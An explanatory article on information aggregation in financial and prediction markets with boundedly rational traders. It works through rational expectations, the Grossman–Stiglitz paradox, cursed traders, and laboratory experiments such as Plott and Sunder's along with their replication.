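# How well markets aggregate private information when traders are boundedly rational

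## Dispersed information and what an efficient price would be

Information aggregation is the process by which a market price comes to combine what many traders separately know. Among the traders in a mining company's shares, a geologist may have seen one drill core, a shipping clerk may know how many trucks left the site last month, and a fund manager may have spoken to two of the company's customers. Each knows a little, much of it unreliable, and none could say with confidence what a share is worth, but their trades produce a single price. Betting markets on elections raise the same problem, since each canvasser knows only some streets. The question is whether the price ends up where it would if someone had collected all this information and weighed it correctly.

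Most of the theory assumes that traders can reason without limit. Real traders are boundedly rational, meaning that they use simple or incomplete rules. To judge how much those rules distort prices, we first need to know what the efficient price would be and whether even a market of fully rational traders could reach it.

### Hayek's argument

The optimistic answer goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) on the ground that the knowledge an economy runs on never exists in one place for a planner to use. In his example, the price of tin rises because a source of supply has dried up or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Manufacturers who use tin cut back or substitute other materials without needing to know which happened, and most never find out. Together, these adjustments bring about roughly what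 "one single mind" with all the information might have chosen. Hayek was most impressed by how little each participant has to know, though he did not think the adjustments were perfect.

John Maynard Keynes had taken a more pessimistic view in 1936, comparing professional investment to a newspaper contest in which entrants try to guess which faces the other entrants will find prettiest. Vives, in *Information and learning in markets*, presents the two views as opposite ends of a debate that is still active.

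The tin example leaves out a difficulty. A solder manufacturer knows what tin is worth to her business and only has to compare that with the price, whereas a buyer of mining shares does not know what the shares are worth, and the price is itself evidence of their value.

### The pooled signal

Suppose 100 traders initially believe that an asset's payoff has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The asset will actually pay 70. Each trader receives a private signal, which the others don't see, equal to the true payoff plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 10.

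A trader whose signal is 70 should not take it at face value. The signal and the starting belief are equally reliable, so Bayes' rule puts her best estimate halfway between them, at 60. Someone who saw all 100 signals could do far better, because the errors largely cancel: the average signal has a standard deviation of only 10/√100 = 1. If the signals average 70, that average deserves a weight of 100/101 and the starting belief a weight of 1/101:

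pooled estimate = (100/101) × 70 + (1/101) × 50 ≈ 69.8

This is the asset's fundamental value, what it would be worth to someone who had all the traders' information. It differs slightly from 70, which nobody can know, and it would be lower if the signals happened to average 68.

Informational efficiency is how close the market price comes to the fundamental value. Allocative efficiency is how much of the possible gain from trade the traders realise, and it can be high even when prices carry little information. If bakers value a sack of wheat at 30 and farmers value it at 10, farmers can sell to bakers at any price in between, however poorly that price forecasts the next harvest. Allocative efficiency can also be low when prices are informative. Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, pointed out that stock prices, often thought the most informative prices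 in the economy, have no direct role in allocating equity capital, because managers decide how much to invest.

*Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), by the financial economist Eugene Fama, supplies the standard vocabulary for informational efficiency. It calls a market efficient if prices "fully reflect" available information, and it sorts tests of efficiency by the information they concern. The weak form covers only past prices. The semi-strong form covers all public information, such as earnings announcements, and the strong form adds what only some investors know. In the example, a price of 50 satisfies the semi-strong form because the starting belief reflects all the public information, while the strong form requires a price of 69.8. Whether markets aggregate private information is therefore a question about the strong form, which Fama did not expect to hold exactly.

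### Rational expectations equilibrium

How could a price reach 69.8 when nobody who trades has seen more than one signal? Sanford Grossman gave the first full answer in 1976, with a model that Liu (2024), in *Grossman (1976) Notes*, derives step by step. Each trader buys more of the asset the further her estimate lies above the price, and less the more uncertain or risk-averse she is:

demand = (estimate − price) / (risk aversion × variance of the payoff given what she knows)

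The interest rate is zero here to keep the formula short. Suppose first that all traders are equally risk-averse and each bases their estimate only on their own signal. The price that balances buying and selling then varies only with the average of the 100 signals. A trader who knows the formula can infer that average from the price. Because the average is much better evidence than her own signal, she revises her estimate and her order. Everyone else does the same, so the old price no longer balances the market.

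Traders stop revising when they reach a rational expectations equilibrium, where every trader correctly infers from the price what others know and no one wants to trade differently. If the asset is in zero net supply, so that every unit one trader holds is a unit another owes, the equilibrium price in the example is 69.8. Every trader infers the average signal from the price, estimates the asset's value at 69.8, and is content to hold none of it. With a positive supply, the price is a little lower to compensate holders for bearing risk, but it still reveals the average signal.

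Once the price reveals the average signal, a trader's own signal is redundant, and her order no longer depends on it. If that holds for all 100 traders, it is unclear how the signals got into the price. There may be no actual trading procedure that produces a fully revealing equilibrium, which Vives (2014), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, lists among the known defects of such equilibria. A related defect is that the traders learn from the price while ignoring their own effect on it, which makes sense only in a very large market.

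### The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox

A worse problem appears when signals cost money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz asked who would pay for information that the price already reveals. In the example, a trader who stops buying her signal can infer the average of the other 99 from the price. If that average is 70, the pooled estimate is still 69.8, and its standard deviation rises only from 0.995 to 1. She saves the fee and loses almost no accuracy. But every trader can reason this way, and if they all stop paying, the price stays at 50 and reveals nothing. A signal is then worth buying again, since it cuts the buyer's standard deviation from 10 to about 7. If the fee is low enough, neither situation can last, and the market has no equilibrium.

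Their way out was noise. In their model part of the asset's return is open to anyone who pays a cost *c*, and the rest nobody can learn. The supply of the asset also varies at random, so that an uninformed trader who sees a high price cannot tell good news from short supply. Traders keep buying information until the informed and the uninformed do equally well. As long as some pay and some do not, the squared correlation between the price and what the informed traders know works out as

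ρ² = 1 − (e^(2*ac*) − 1)/*n*

where *a* is risk aversion and *n* is the variance of the learnable part of the return divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. With *n* = 1 and *ac* = 0.048, ρ² is about 0.9. Cheaper or better information raises it. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula at all, which is surprising. More noise makes information more profitable, more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

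When information is costly, the strong form of market efficiency cannot hold exactly, and informed traders recover the cost of their information by trading on the remaining pricing error. Grossman and Stiglitz wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it". Later models often replace random supply with noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the fundamental value.

Other economists have questioned whether noise is needed. Vives's model does not need it when the asset is worth somewhat different amounts to different traders, as central-bank cash is to different banks. A trader's signal then also carries information about her own valuation, which the price cannot reveal, so she has a reason to pay for the signal as long as the valuations are not too closely correlated. Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*,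 goes further and traces full revelation to one convenient assumption in the standard models, that a trader's willingness to take a given dollar risk does not change with her wealth.

An asset that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise illustrates Breugem's argument. The correct way to pool independent signals is to add their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Traders with logarithmic utility, whose appetite for risk grows with wealth, instead produce a price that averages their probabilities. Suppose three equally wealthy groups start from even odds and trade on their own signals. If their estimates are 90%, 50% and 50%, the price is 63.3 cents and the correctly pooled probability is 90%. If their estimates are 70%, 70% and 50%, the price is again 63.3 cents, but the pooled probability is 84%, so nobody can infer the correct probability from that price. Breugem's numerical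 solutions for three groups show that some information stays hidden even when traders learn from the price. A price that differs from the fundamental value is therefore not enough to show that traders are irrational.

### What full rationality asks of a trader

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that new private information cannot lead risk-averse traders to trade again if they have already made every mutually beneficial trade, agree on how to interpret news, and have common knowledge that they are all rational. A trader who offers a bet must have a reason to want it, so a rational counterparty treats the offer as evidence against accepting.

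They illustrated the reasoning with a small bet between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the outcome is A and pays him a dollar if it is B. There are five possible states, and Ann and Bob each learn only roughly which one has occurred.

| State | Chance of this state with A | Chance of this state with B | Ann learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
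| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose state 3 occurs. Ann knows the state is 3 or 4, so she thinks A is two-thirds likely. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, so he thinks B is two-thirds likely. If both are naive, they accept the bet. A more careful Ann considers what she can infer from Bob's acceptance. He would favour B in both state 3 and state 4, so she concludes that she has learned nothing and still bets.

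Fully rational traders would reason several steps further. In state 1, Bob would know the state and refuse. So if Ann had learned "1 or 2", she would infer from Bob's acceptance that the state was 2, where she usually loses, and she would refuse. Bob, who has learned "2 or 3", can therefore infer from Ann's acceptance that the state is 3, where the bet is a coin toss. The same argument, starting from state 5, rules out state 4 for Ann. If both are even slightly risk-averse, they decline.

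That example has only two people and five states. A trader in Grossman's market must also know how the price depends on everyone's information, and therefore something about other people's wealth and tolerance for risk. Milgrom and Stokey thought this implausible, and showed that traders need to know less when they can compare prices before and after the news. Even then, they must know much more than Hayek's tin users, who needed to know almost nothing.

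Some researchers define market efficiency relative to traders' limits. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2018) calls a market efficient relative to a given memory length if no strategy that uses only that many past price changes can make a profit. The paper proves that for any memory length, there is a price pattern from which no trader with that memory can profit, but a trader who remembers one more price change can.

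Traders can fall short of the rational benchmark in many ways, but three matter most for aggregation. They may act only on their own signal and ignore the information in prices. Laboratory markets can test for this directly because the experimenter knows every signal. Traders may also forecast from past prices, as under adaptive expectations, where a trader revises her forecast by a fixed fraction of her last error. Finally, they may copy others, which can lead to an information cascade, in which everyone rationally ignores their own signal and their actions add no new information.

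### Prediction markets and the measurement of error

In a laboratory or a simulation, the researcher hands out the signals and can therefore compute the fundamental value. The forecast error is the distance between the price and that value, so a price of 60 in the example is off by 9.8. Nobody can calculate this error for real shares. Prediction markets come closer to allowing it, because their contracts pay out according to an observable outcome.

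The basic contract pays a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call this contract "winner-take-all" in *Prediction Markets*. On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, such contracts trade between 1 and 99 cents. A trader who thinks an event is 70% likely and buys at 62 cents expects to gain 8 cents per contract, and such purchases push the price up. People therefore read the price as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn against equating the market's expectation with its typical participant's.

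The fundamental value of such a contract is the probability of the event given all the traders' information. A single outcome is weak evidence of that probability, since an event with a true 62% chance fails to happen 38% of the time. Measuring the accuracy of prices therefore requires many contracts, and there are two common ways to do it.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. As Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, puts it, contracts that trade at 62 cents should pay off about 62% of the time. The simplest check sorts contracts into price bins and compares each bin's average price with the share that paid. Le instead fits a line:

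log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price

Perfect calibration means *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope above 1 means prices are too close to 50 cents. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, for instance, events priced at 70 cents happen about 78% of the time.

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a long dispute over how to grade weather forecasts. For yes/no events it is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with the result counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

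Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Even a perfect price does not score zero when the outcome is uncertain. If an event's true chance is 62%, a price of 62 cents scores 0.236 on average and a price of 52 cents scores 0.246. Because the gap is so small, it takes a great many contracts to distinguish an accurate market from one that is ten points off.

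A market can be perfectly calibrated and still aggregate no private information. If 300 of 1,000 contracts will pay $1 and every contract trades at 30 cents, the market is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.21, but the prices reflect no information about any particular event. Suppose traders' private signals then move 250 of the contracts to 90 cents, of which 225 pay, and the other 750 to 10 cents, of which 75 pay. The market is still perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score falls to 0.09 because prices now reflect the traders' private information.

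Calibration also depends on when the price is taken. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi sports contracts and found that prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from calibration as expiry approached. A single figure for a whole exchange can therefore average well-calibrated periods with poorly calibrated ones.

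## Traders who act only on their own information

Suppose none of the 100 traders in the example learns from the price. The signals average 70, and each trader gives equal weight to her own signal and the starting belief of 50, so the traders' estimates average 60. If they are equally risk-averse, buying and selling balance at the average estimate, so the price settles at 60, although the fundamental value is 69.8.

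Adding traders does not bring the price closer to the fundamental value. If the signals average 70, the fundamental value is 68.2 with ten traders and 69.98 with 1,000, while the price is 60 in both cases. Averaging the traders' estimates cancels the errors in their signals but gives the starting belief too much weight. A trader with one signal is right to give the starting belief half the weight. Averaging 100 such estimates in effect counts the same starting belief 100 times, so its weight stays at one half, whereas someone who saw all 100 signals would give it a weight of 1/101.

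More accurate individual signals do make the price more accurate. If the error in each signal had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, each trader would give her signal 80% of the weight and the price would be 66. The accuracy of the price therefore depends on how much a typical trader knows by herself, and hardly at all on the traders' combined information.

Anyone who knows how a price of 60 came about can still work out the average signal from it. The price lies halfway between 50 and the average signal, so the average signal must be 70.

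### Cursed traders

Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019) built a full model of this behaviour in *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*. They call such traders "cursed", after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to overpay because she ignores what others' lower bids imply about the value.

A buyer who ignores what a seller's acceptance implies about an asset's value can overpay. Suppose the asset is worth the same to both, but only the seller knows its value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer makes one offer, and the seller accepts only if the asset is worth no more than that. An accepted offer therefore buys an asset worth half the offer on average, so a rational buyer offers nothing. A fully cursed buyer correctly predicts how often the seller will accept, but thinks acceptance is unrelated to the value.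 She expects to receive an asset worth 50 on average whatever she offers, so 25 seems to her the best offer. If the seller accepts, she gets an asset worth 12.5 on average.

In the market model, cursed traders follow the same demand formula as Grossman's traders, but their estimates leave out the evidence in the price. Let *t* be the precision of the starting belief (one divided by its variance), *s* the precision of each signal and *N* the number of traders. Then

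rational price = starting belief + [*Ns*/(*t* + *Ns*)] × (average signal − starting belief)

cursed price = starting belief + [*s*/(*t* + *s*)] × (average signal − starting belief)

The second formula does not include the number of traders. Traders may also be partly cursed, to a degree χ between 0 and 1. The price is then (1 − χ) times the rational price plus χ times the cursed price. With χ = 0.5, the price in the example is 64.9.

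Because the price moves too little when the signals arrive, it tends to keep moving in the same direction later. In the example, each dollar of the initial price change predicts a further change of 98 cents by the time the asset pays out. Share prices also show this kind of momentum, though neglect of prices is only one possible cause.

Public information, by contrast, gets too much weight in the price. Suppose a published report, as reliable as one private signal, puts the payoff at 40. The fundamental value falls only from 69.8 to 69.5, but each cursed trader now gives the report a third of the weight, so the price drops from 60 to 53.3. As Eyster and colleagues show, a favourable public signal therefore predicts a later fall in the price once past price changes are held constant. Without that control, the signal does not predict later price changes, because each trader weighs it correctly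 given what she knows.

If traders differ, the price also weights their private signals wrongly relative to one another. A less risk-averse trader trades more on the same evidence, so her signal affects the price more than its precision warrants. An observer then can't recover the pooled estimate from the price. In a 2015 version of the paper, Eyster and colleagues found that a trader with a better signal can be worse off than one with a poorer signal, because she takes on too much risk.

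The model was partly meant to explain why people trade so much. In 2007, annual turnover in shares was 215%, whereas Milgrom and Stokey's theorem implies that rational traders would not trade on private information alone. Cursed traders do, and each of them trades more as the market grows, because her own signal differs more from the average of 100 signals than from the average of two. Overconfident traders exaggerate the precision of their own signals but read the price correctly. In a large market, they recognize that the price reflects far more information than they have, so they almost stop trading. If traders had no other motive to trade, publishing everyone's signals would distinguish the two explanations, because cursed traders would stop trading and overconfident traders would carry on as before.

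### When some traders are rational

A rational trader who sees the price rise from 50 to 60 infers that the signals average about 70, so she buys. Cursed traders sell to her because the price now exceeds their average estimate. Rational traders therefore follow momentum and profit at the expense of cursed traders. Trading volume can be higher than if everyone were cursed.

How far they correct the price depends on how sure they can be of the payoff. The table below shows the prices that the equations of Eyster and colleagues give for the running example. In the last column, the payoff also has a component, with a standard deviation of 10, that nobody has a signal about.

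| Rational traders out of 100 | Price in the original example | Price with an unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| 10 | 68.3 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 69.6 | 65.7 |

In the original example, ten rational traders nearly eliminate the error. Each can infer the payoff to within about 1, compared with about 7 for a cursed trader. Because demand is divided by the variance, a rational trader trades roughly 50 times as much as a cursed one on the same expected gain. When the payoff includes the unpredictable part, she faces nearly as much risk as a cursed trader and trades only about one and a half times as much. The original example also overstates the influence of the rational minority because, in the second row, a single trader takes the other side of the market from 99 people, which would require a great deal of capital.

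### Yes/no contracts

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) asked what justifies reading the price of a yes/no contract as a probability if traders simply hold different beliefs. He assumed that traders are risk-neutral, so each spends her whole budget on the side she thinks is underpriced.

Suppose all budgets are equal and a share *s* of traders thinks the event more likely than the price *p*. They buy "yes" contracts at *p*, and the others buy "no" contracts at 1 − *p*. A dollar buys 1/*p* contracts of the first kind or 1/(1 − *p*) of the second. The exchange issues the two kinds in pairs, so the market balances when

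*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)

which requires *s* = *p*. The price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it. At 33 cents, a third of the traders think the event more likely than 33% and two-thirds think it less likely. With unequal budgets, as long as wealth is unrelated to belief, the result is the same; otherwise *s* is a share of the money instead of the traders.

Such a price only loosely constrains the average belief, which can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². The range is 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, but only about 90% to almost 100% at 95 cents.

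A risk-neutral trader bets everything whether she thinks the price is off by one point or by forty. In the earlier example, where three groups estimated 90%, 50% and 50%, risk-neutral traders would leave the price at 50 cents instead of 63.3 cents, so the first group's strong evidence would not affect it.

Learning a little from the price would not fix this. If a trader who thinks "yes" is 70% likely sees a price of 50 cents and lowers her estimate to 60%, she still spends her whole budget on "yes". Manski shows that the price does not change as long as nobody's revised estimate crosses it. Partial learning does help in the cursed-trader model, because a trader in that model buys more when the price is further from her estimate.

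Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that risk neutrality is an extreme assumption. A trader with logarithmic utility and belief *q* buys

wealth × (*q* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

contracts, so she trades twice as much on a gap of 20 points as on one of 10. That is why the price in Breugem's example was the average belief; when wealth differs, it is the average weighted by wealth. For other degrees of risk aversion, Wolfers and Zitzewitz computed prices numerically. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief, and risk-neutral traders produced the largest gaps. Prices between 20 and 80 cents were generally very close to the average.

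Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had some evidence from an actual market. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while in polls about 62% of people thought Bush more likely to win than John Kerry. Assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, they looked for distributions of belief that fitted both numbers, and the averages of those distributions were all close to 55%. However, their calculations show the smallest errors for prices near 50 cents, so this was an easy case.

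The reply is convincing on the relation between prices and average beliefs, but the average belief can be far from the fundamental value. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest treating each belief as the true probability plus random noise, in which case averaging works well. That description does not fit beliefs that start from a shared prior, because they all lean towards that prior. Suppose ten traders start at even odds and each receives an independent signal that is right 60% of the time. If seven signals point to "yes" and three to "no", the average belief is 54%, but the pooled probability is 83.5%, because the three "no" signals cancel three of the "yes" signals and each of the remaining four multiplies the odds by 1.5. A price of 54 cents would match the average belief but leave out most of the information in the signals.

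Limited wealth can make prices underreact to news even when every trader sees and understands it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, studied traders who start with different opinions but agree on what new information means. Suppose their estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their budgets are equal and fixed, and the price is 50 cents. News arrives that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. A trader who began at 50% moves to 80%, but by Manski's condition the price rises only to 66.7 cents. At the higher price an optimist's budget buys fewer contracts and a pessimist's buys more, so the marginal trader is now one who began at 33%. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that prices underreact more when initial opinions differ more. They also found underreaction without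 a fixed limit on bets, if traders become less risk-averse as they grow richer.

### Random traders and the gains from trade

A famous experiment seems to suggest that traders need hardly any intelligence for a market to work. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced people with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both name prices at any time. Each simulated buyer had a fixed value for a unit of the good, and each seller a fixed cost. When the programs could name any price from 1 to 200, they realised between 49% and 90% of the possible gains from trade across five markets. When Gode and Sunder forbade them to trade at a loss, they realised at least 97% in every market. Human traders realised between 90% and 100%.

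The rule against losses accounts for most of the market's efficiency. If no buyer can pay more than her value and no seller can accept less than his cost, every trade produces a gain, and the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs are the most likely to trade.

These markets had high allocative efficiency, but the price had no dispersed information to aggregate. Each program had its own value or cost, which did not depend on the others' information, as with the solder manufacturer who buys tin. In the running example, a trader who bid at random but never above her own estimate would seldom pay the fundamental value of 69.8, because only two or three estimates in 100 are that high.

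### Learning how much to trade on a signal

Traders who never infer anything from prices can still make prices accurate if they face the same situations repeatedly. Berg, Marsili and colleagues, in *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information*, modelled a market in which one of many possible states occurs at random each period and determines an asset's return. Instead of the state, each trader sees only a plus or a minus, given by a fixed private code, drawn at random, that assigns one of the two to each state. One trader's signal reveals very little about the state, but all the signals together almost always identify it.

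The traders decide how much to invest before they know the price, which is the total amount invested divided by a fixed supply. Afterwards each adjusts the amount she will invest the next time she sees the same signal:

change in investment = learning rate × (return − price)

Efficiency depends on the number of states per trader. When this ratio is high, the price hardly responds to the state. As traders join, the error shrinks, and below a critical ratio the price equals the return in every state. De Martino and Galla derived the critical ratio by a different method in *Dynamics of adaptive agents with asymmetric information* and confirmed the results in simulations. By their formula, the threshold for 100 traders is about 66 states when the standard deviation of returns is a tenth of their mean. If returns vary twice as much, it falls to about 39.

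The threshold is sharp because every trader who still invests removes one kind of pricing error. If the asset were underpriced on average whenever a trader saw a plus, she would invest more after each plus until the underpricing was gone. With few traders, errors survive in combinations of states that nobody's signal picks out, but once there are enough traders, no such combination is left. In De Martino and Galla's solution, the threshold comes where the number of states equals the number of traders who still invest. In the first case above, about 34 of the 100 traders have given up by then because they can't find a profit.

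Unlike these traders, cursed traders fail to bring the price close to the right value, because each trades only as much as her own signal justifies in isolation. In the running example, the price would be 70, almost exactly right, if every trader mistakenly took her signal at face value. Berg and colleagues' traders reach a similar result by trial and error, since each keeps raising her investment as long as that is profitable. Faster learning makes their prices more volatile but does not change the average error.

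Markets with more sophisticated traders do worse by this measure. When Berg and colleagues let traders allow for their own effect on the price, there was no longer a threshold, and the error shrank gradually as traders joined but never reached zero. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, note that these traders use their signals much less than naive ones do, to avoid moving the price against themselves. They earn a small profit, while naive traders earn nothing and the price reflects all the information naive traders have.

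The model helps its traders by assuming that they have unlimited money and that the same states recur forever with the same returns, so each trader has time to learn how useful her signal is. A trader who hears a rumour about a particular merger or election can't learn from repetition in this way.

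## Reading other traders' information from the price

Cursed traders leave information in the price that a careful observer could recover. Laboratory markets can show whether people actually recover it.

### An asset worth 50, 240 or 490

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder ran the classic test, published as *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (1988). In one of their markets, twelve students at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad traded certificates that would pay 50, 240 or 490 francs, an experimental currency, at the end of the period, with each value equally likely. Plott and Sunder told half the traders one of the two values the certificate would not pay, and told the other half the second. If it was going to pay 50, six traders learned "not 240" and six learned "not 490". No trader knew the value, but any two with different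 clues could have worked it out together. Everyone knew how the experimenters chose the clues, but not who had which clue.

Suppose the certificate will pay 50. Traders who know it won't pay 240 are left with 50 and 490, so they value it at their average, 270. Traders who know it won't pay 490 value it at 145. The first group buys from the second, and the price rises to about 270. Each trader had 25,000 francs to spend, enough to buy all 48 certificates at that price, so the most optimistic group sets the price, rather than the average trader.

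A more careful trader asks what someone with the clue "not 50" would do. That person would value the certificate at 365 and keep buying above 270. Nobody is buying above 270, so nobody has that clue. The experimenters always give out both false values, so the true value must be 50, and the price should fall to 50.

The other two cases take one more step. If the certificate will pay 490, the clues are "not 50" and "not 240", and the price first rises to 365. Traders who know "not 240" infer from any price above 270 that somebody knows "not 50". That leaves only 490, so they buy and push the price past 365. If the certificate will pay 240, the clues are "not 50" and "not 490", and the price again rises to 365. Traders who know "not 490" conclude that the value is 240 and have no reason to buy. Traders who know "not 50" must notice that the price has stopped at 365 and realise that it would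 have gone higher if the value were 490.

Plott and Sunder compared prices with the predictions of three models. In the rational-expectations model, every trader fully infers the others' information from the price, and the price equals the true value. In the prior-information model, traders apply Bayes' rule to their own clue and ignore the price, like fully cursed traders, so the price is the highest of their estimates. In the maximin model, a trader pays no more than the lowest value her clue leaves possible, and the price is the highest of these amounts.

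| Certificate pays | Clues | Rational expectations | Prior information | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | not 240, not 490 | 50 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | not 50, not 490 | 240 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | not 50, not 240 | 490 | 365 | 240 |

Rational expectations and maximin predict the same price in two of the three cases. A price near 50 or 240 is therefore weak evidence that traders have inferred each other's information, since very cautious traders would produce the same price without doing so.

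### Three kinds of market

Plott and Sunder (1983), in a working paper with the same title, describe how the experiments developed. They initially expected rational expectations to work, but prices in their first series, where traders exchanged a single certificate that paid different amounts to different people, did not approach the rational-expectations values. They then assumed that aggregation would never happen and looked for a counterexample. The second series kept the different payoffs but used a separate contract for each state, which paid only if that state occurred. The third series used a single certificate again, but it paid everyone the same, as in the example above. Rational expectations predicted prices better than both rival models in the second and third series, although in theory all three kinds of market should have worked equally well.

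Bids are hard to interpret when traders have different payoffs. In one market, the certificate paid some traders 140, 260 or 600 francs in the three states, others 460, 180 or 120, and the rest 200, 320 or 400. Traders didn't know each other's payoffs. With equally likely states, a bid of 350 might come from a trader in the first group who had ruled out the second state and valued the certificate at 370, or from one in the last group who had ruled out the first state and valued it at 360. If each state has its own contract instead, anyone who has ruled out a state will sell that state's contract at any positive price, whatever her own payoffs. Plott and Sunder suspected that aggregation depends on whether traders can tell why others are buying or selling.

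### The replication

The two successful series included only five markets. For prices, Plott and Sunder reported a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in a one-sided signed-rank test with five observations. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) repeated each of the five markets four times with 144 students at Chapman University in California. They followed the original procedures closely and used an auctioneer who did not know the rational-expectations prices. Like Plott and Sunder, they judged the models only on the last period in which each state occurred, when traders were most experienced.

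On average, prices were closer to the prior-information predictions than to the rational-expectations predictions (p = 0.048). Rational expectations did better than prior information on the share of trades that moved the price no further from the prediction, but on that measure it was not significantly better than maximin. The eight sessions with experienced traders did not support rational expectations any more strongly.

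To combine the two studies, Corgnet and colleagues asked how much someone should now believe that rational expectations predicts prices better than prior information. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

belief = power × prior / [power × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior)]

where power is the chance that the study detects a real advantage and 0.05 is the chance of a false positive. The original study had a power of about 0.946, so a prior of 0.5 rises to 0.95. After a negative result, the formula is

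belief = (1 − power) × prior / [(1 − power) × prior + 0.95 × (1 − prior)]

The replication was much larger, with a power above 0.9999, so the probability of 0.95 falls to about 0.002. Even someone who started at 0.99 should end at 0.16. These figures assume that any real advantage is as large as the original data implied. A smaller advantage would be easier to miss, so the probability that rational expectations has any advantage is higher than 0.002.

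Corgnet and colleagues then tested equal payoffs with a contract for each state, the one combination that Plott and Sunder had left out. In all eight sessions, run with new students, prices were closer to the rational expectations prediction than to the prior information or maximin predictions (p = 0.012 for each comparison). On average, prices differed from the rational expectations prediction by 48 francs, compared with 127 for prior information and 167 for maximin. On a second measure, based on the likelihood of the observed prices, rational expectations did not do significantly better than prior information.

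| | Same payoffs for everyone | Different payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One certificate | Original succeeded, replication failed | Original failed |
| A contract for each state | New markets succeeded | Original succeeded, replication failed |

Traders in the new markets needed practice. One contract paid 525 francs if the third state occurred. When that state came up in the first period, the contract traded at an average of 230. It reached 428 in the fifth period, 531 in the sixth and 510 in the twelfth. Prices of worthless contracts did not fall to zero. In the thirteenth and last period, when a different state occurred, the same contract still cost 65.

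The published version, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2022), reaches the same conclusions and calls aggregation in asset markets "fragile". The successful combination is also the usual design of real prediction markets, where a contract pays every holder the same amount. But in their 2020 draft, Corgnet and colleagues warned that the original results had once looked just as convincing, and asked for an independent replication of the new ones.

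### How much private information gets into the price

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, developed a way to estimate directly how much of traders' information the price contains, which a contest between models does not show. They used experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what information each trader held. The data covered 664 markets from five studies, according to Galanis's *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026). They found that prices included almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. In Fama's terms, the markets were roughly semi-strong efficient but far from strong-form efficient.

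As a rough comparison, the price of 60 in the running example has moved 10 of the 19.8 points that the private signals justify, or about half. A market of cursed traders could therefore plausibly produce a figure like Page and Siemroth's, but so could a market in which some traders infer a lot from the price and others infer nothing.

### Inferring from trades that do not happen

Plott and Sunder's clues make aggregation fairly easy when there is a contract for each state. As Choo, Kaplan and Zultan point out in *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, the true state's contract is the only one that every trader is willing to buy, because each of the others is worthless to half the market. The contract in greatest demand is then the right one. (An Arrow–Debreu security is a contract that pays in only one state.)

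Choo and colleagues designed a harder problem. They divided twelve traders into three groups of four and labelled each group X or O at random. Traders saw the other two groups' labels but not their own group's. They could trade four contracts, one for each possible number of X groups from zero to three, and the contract that matched the actual number paid 100.

Suppose all three groups are X. Everyone sees two Xs and thinks that there are either two or three X groups, so the contracts for two and three both trade at about 50. All traders share these beliefs, and no trade contradicts them. To find the answer, a trader has to consider what would have happened if there were only two X groups. The traders in those groups would each see one X and one O, and they would be buying the contract for one X group. Nobody is buying it, so there must be three.

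If two groups are X and one is O, the O group has an advantage. Its members see two Xs. When they notice people buying the contract for one X group, they realise that somebody sees an O, which can only be their own group. They compete for the contract for two X groups and drive up its price, and the other traders learn from the rise. Choo and colleagues note that a single trader in this position might never push the price up, because she would have nobody to compete with.

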